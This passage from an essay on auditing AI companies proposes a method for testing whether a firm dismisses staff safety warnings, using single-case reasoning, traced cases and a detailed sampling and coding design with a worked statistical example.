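A single case can refute a universal claim, although many objections to studying one organisation assume that the aim is to estimate a rate. OpenAI's research leaders have said that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. One confirmed dismissal for that reason would refute the claim, even if many other employees had raised concerns safely. Companies make many such claims, using words like "always", "never" and "every". A single message can rarely refute a vaguer claim, such as "we take safety seriously".

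A single case can also show how a failure happens. Vaughan re-read NASA's records and explained how careful people came to accept a dangerous fault, which the rate at which warnings were dismissed could not have explained. At an AI company, an assessor might find that a tester's warning reached a product manager, who sent it to a committee that had met the day before and would not meet again until after the launch. The company can fix this without knowing how many other warnings it has lost in the same way.

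How far a conclusion extends depends on the case chosen. The most revealing failures are often those where conditions were favourable, such as when a senior engineer raised a warning with clear test results and a month to spare. If managers dismissed that warning because of the schedule, it's reasonable to suspect that a junior engineer with weaker evidence and two days would have done no better. This is still an inference, since managers may have thought the senior engineer was overconfident, but it is much stronger than one from a hurried exchange late at night.

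For some hazards, the rate at which a company dismisses concerns also matters less than it seems. If one ignored warning could lead to a catastrophe, a company that dismisses 2 per cent of its concerns has no reason to be reassured that another dismisses 10 per cent.

### A design for one company

An assessor with good access could combine a measured rate with a set of traced cases. The following design would address most of these objections, although it would still miss a spoken dismissal that both people deny.

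1. Before anyone reads the messages, the assessor writes the codebook, the hypotheses and the results that would count against them, and deposits them with an outsider. The company adds specific claims about itself that it is prepared to have the assessor test, such as "no product manager can overrule a failed safety test".
2. The company provides every channel, mailbox and ticket queue for the 24 months before staff heard about the assessment, with its retention settings and a list of what it withholds. An independent lawyer checks a sample of the withheld material.
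3. A language model flags possible concerns, and people check a random sample of what it rejects. The assessor sorts the concerns by who had to answer them: safety, research or product staff. From each group the assessor draws 300 safety concerns and 300 warnings about commercial losses, with half of each from either year, and gives extra weight to concerns of the sort that the model tends to miss.
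4. Someone who will not do the coding removes names, dates and later events. They mix the 1,800 threads with 300 safety concerns from a willing organisation in another industry. Two coders then read all 2,100 independently, which at ten minutes a thread takes each of them 350 hours. If their alpha is below 0.67, the assessor publishes no rates, and if it is between 0.67 and 0.79, the rates are tentative.
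5. The assessor traces 30 safety concerns from the first message to the final outcome. Ten are random dismissals, ten are random concerns that managers answered, the company nominates five that it is proud of, and staff nominate five that they think went badly. An interviewer speaks privately to the sender and the recipient of each, and a colleague searches for contrary cases.
6. The assessor reports each group's rates separately, along with the range that the withheld messages allow. A company-wide figure, if the assessor gives one, weights each group by its share of all concerns. The company's reply appears in the same document.

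If a group has 300 threads of each kind and dismissal rates near 10 per cent, the difference between its safety and commercial dismissal rates has a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. The assessor should say that the group puts commercial warnings first only if the difference exceeds its margin and the traced cases support that explanation. Suppose product managers dismissed 81 of 300 safety concerns and 24 of 300 commercial ones, and gave the launch date as their only reason in most of the traced dismissals. The report could then state that product managers at this company dismissed safety warnings more than three times as often as commercial ones, usually to protect a launch date.
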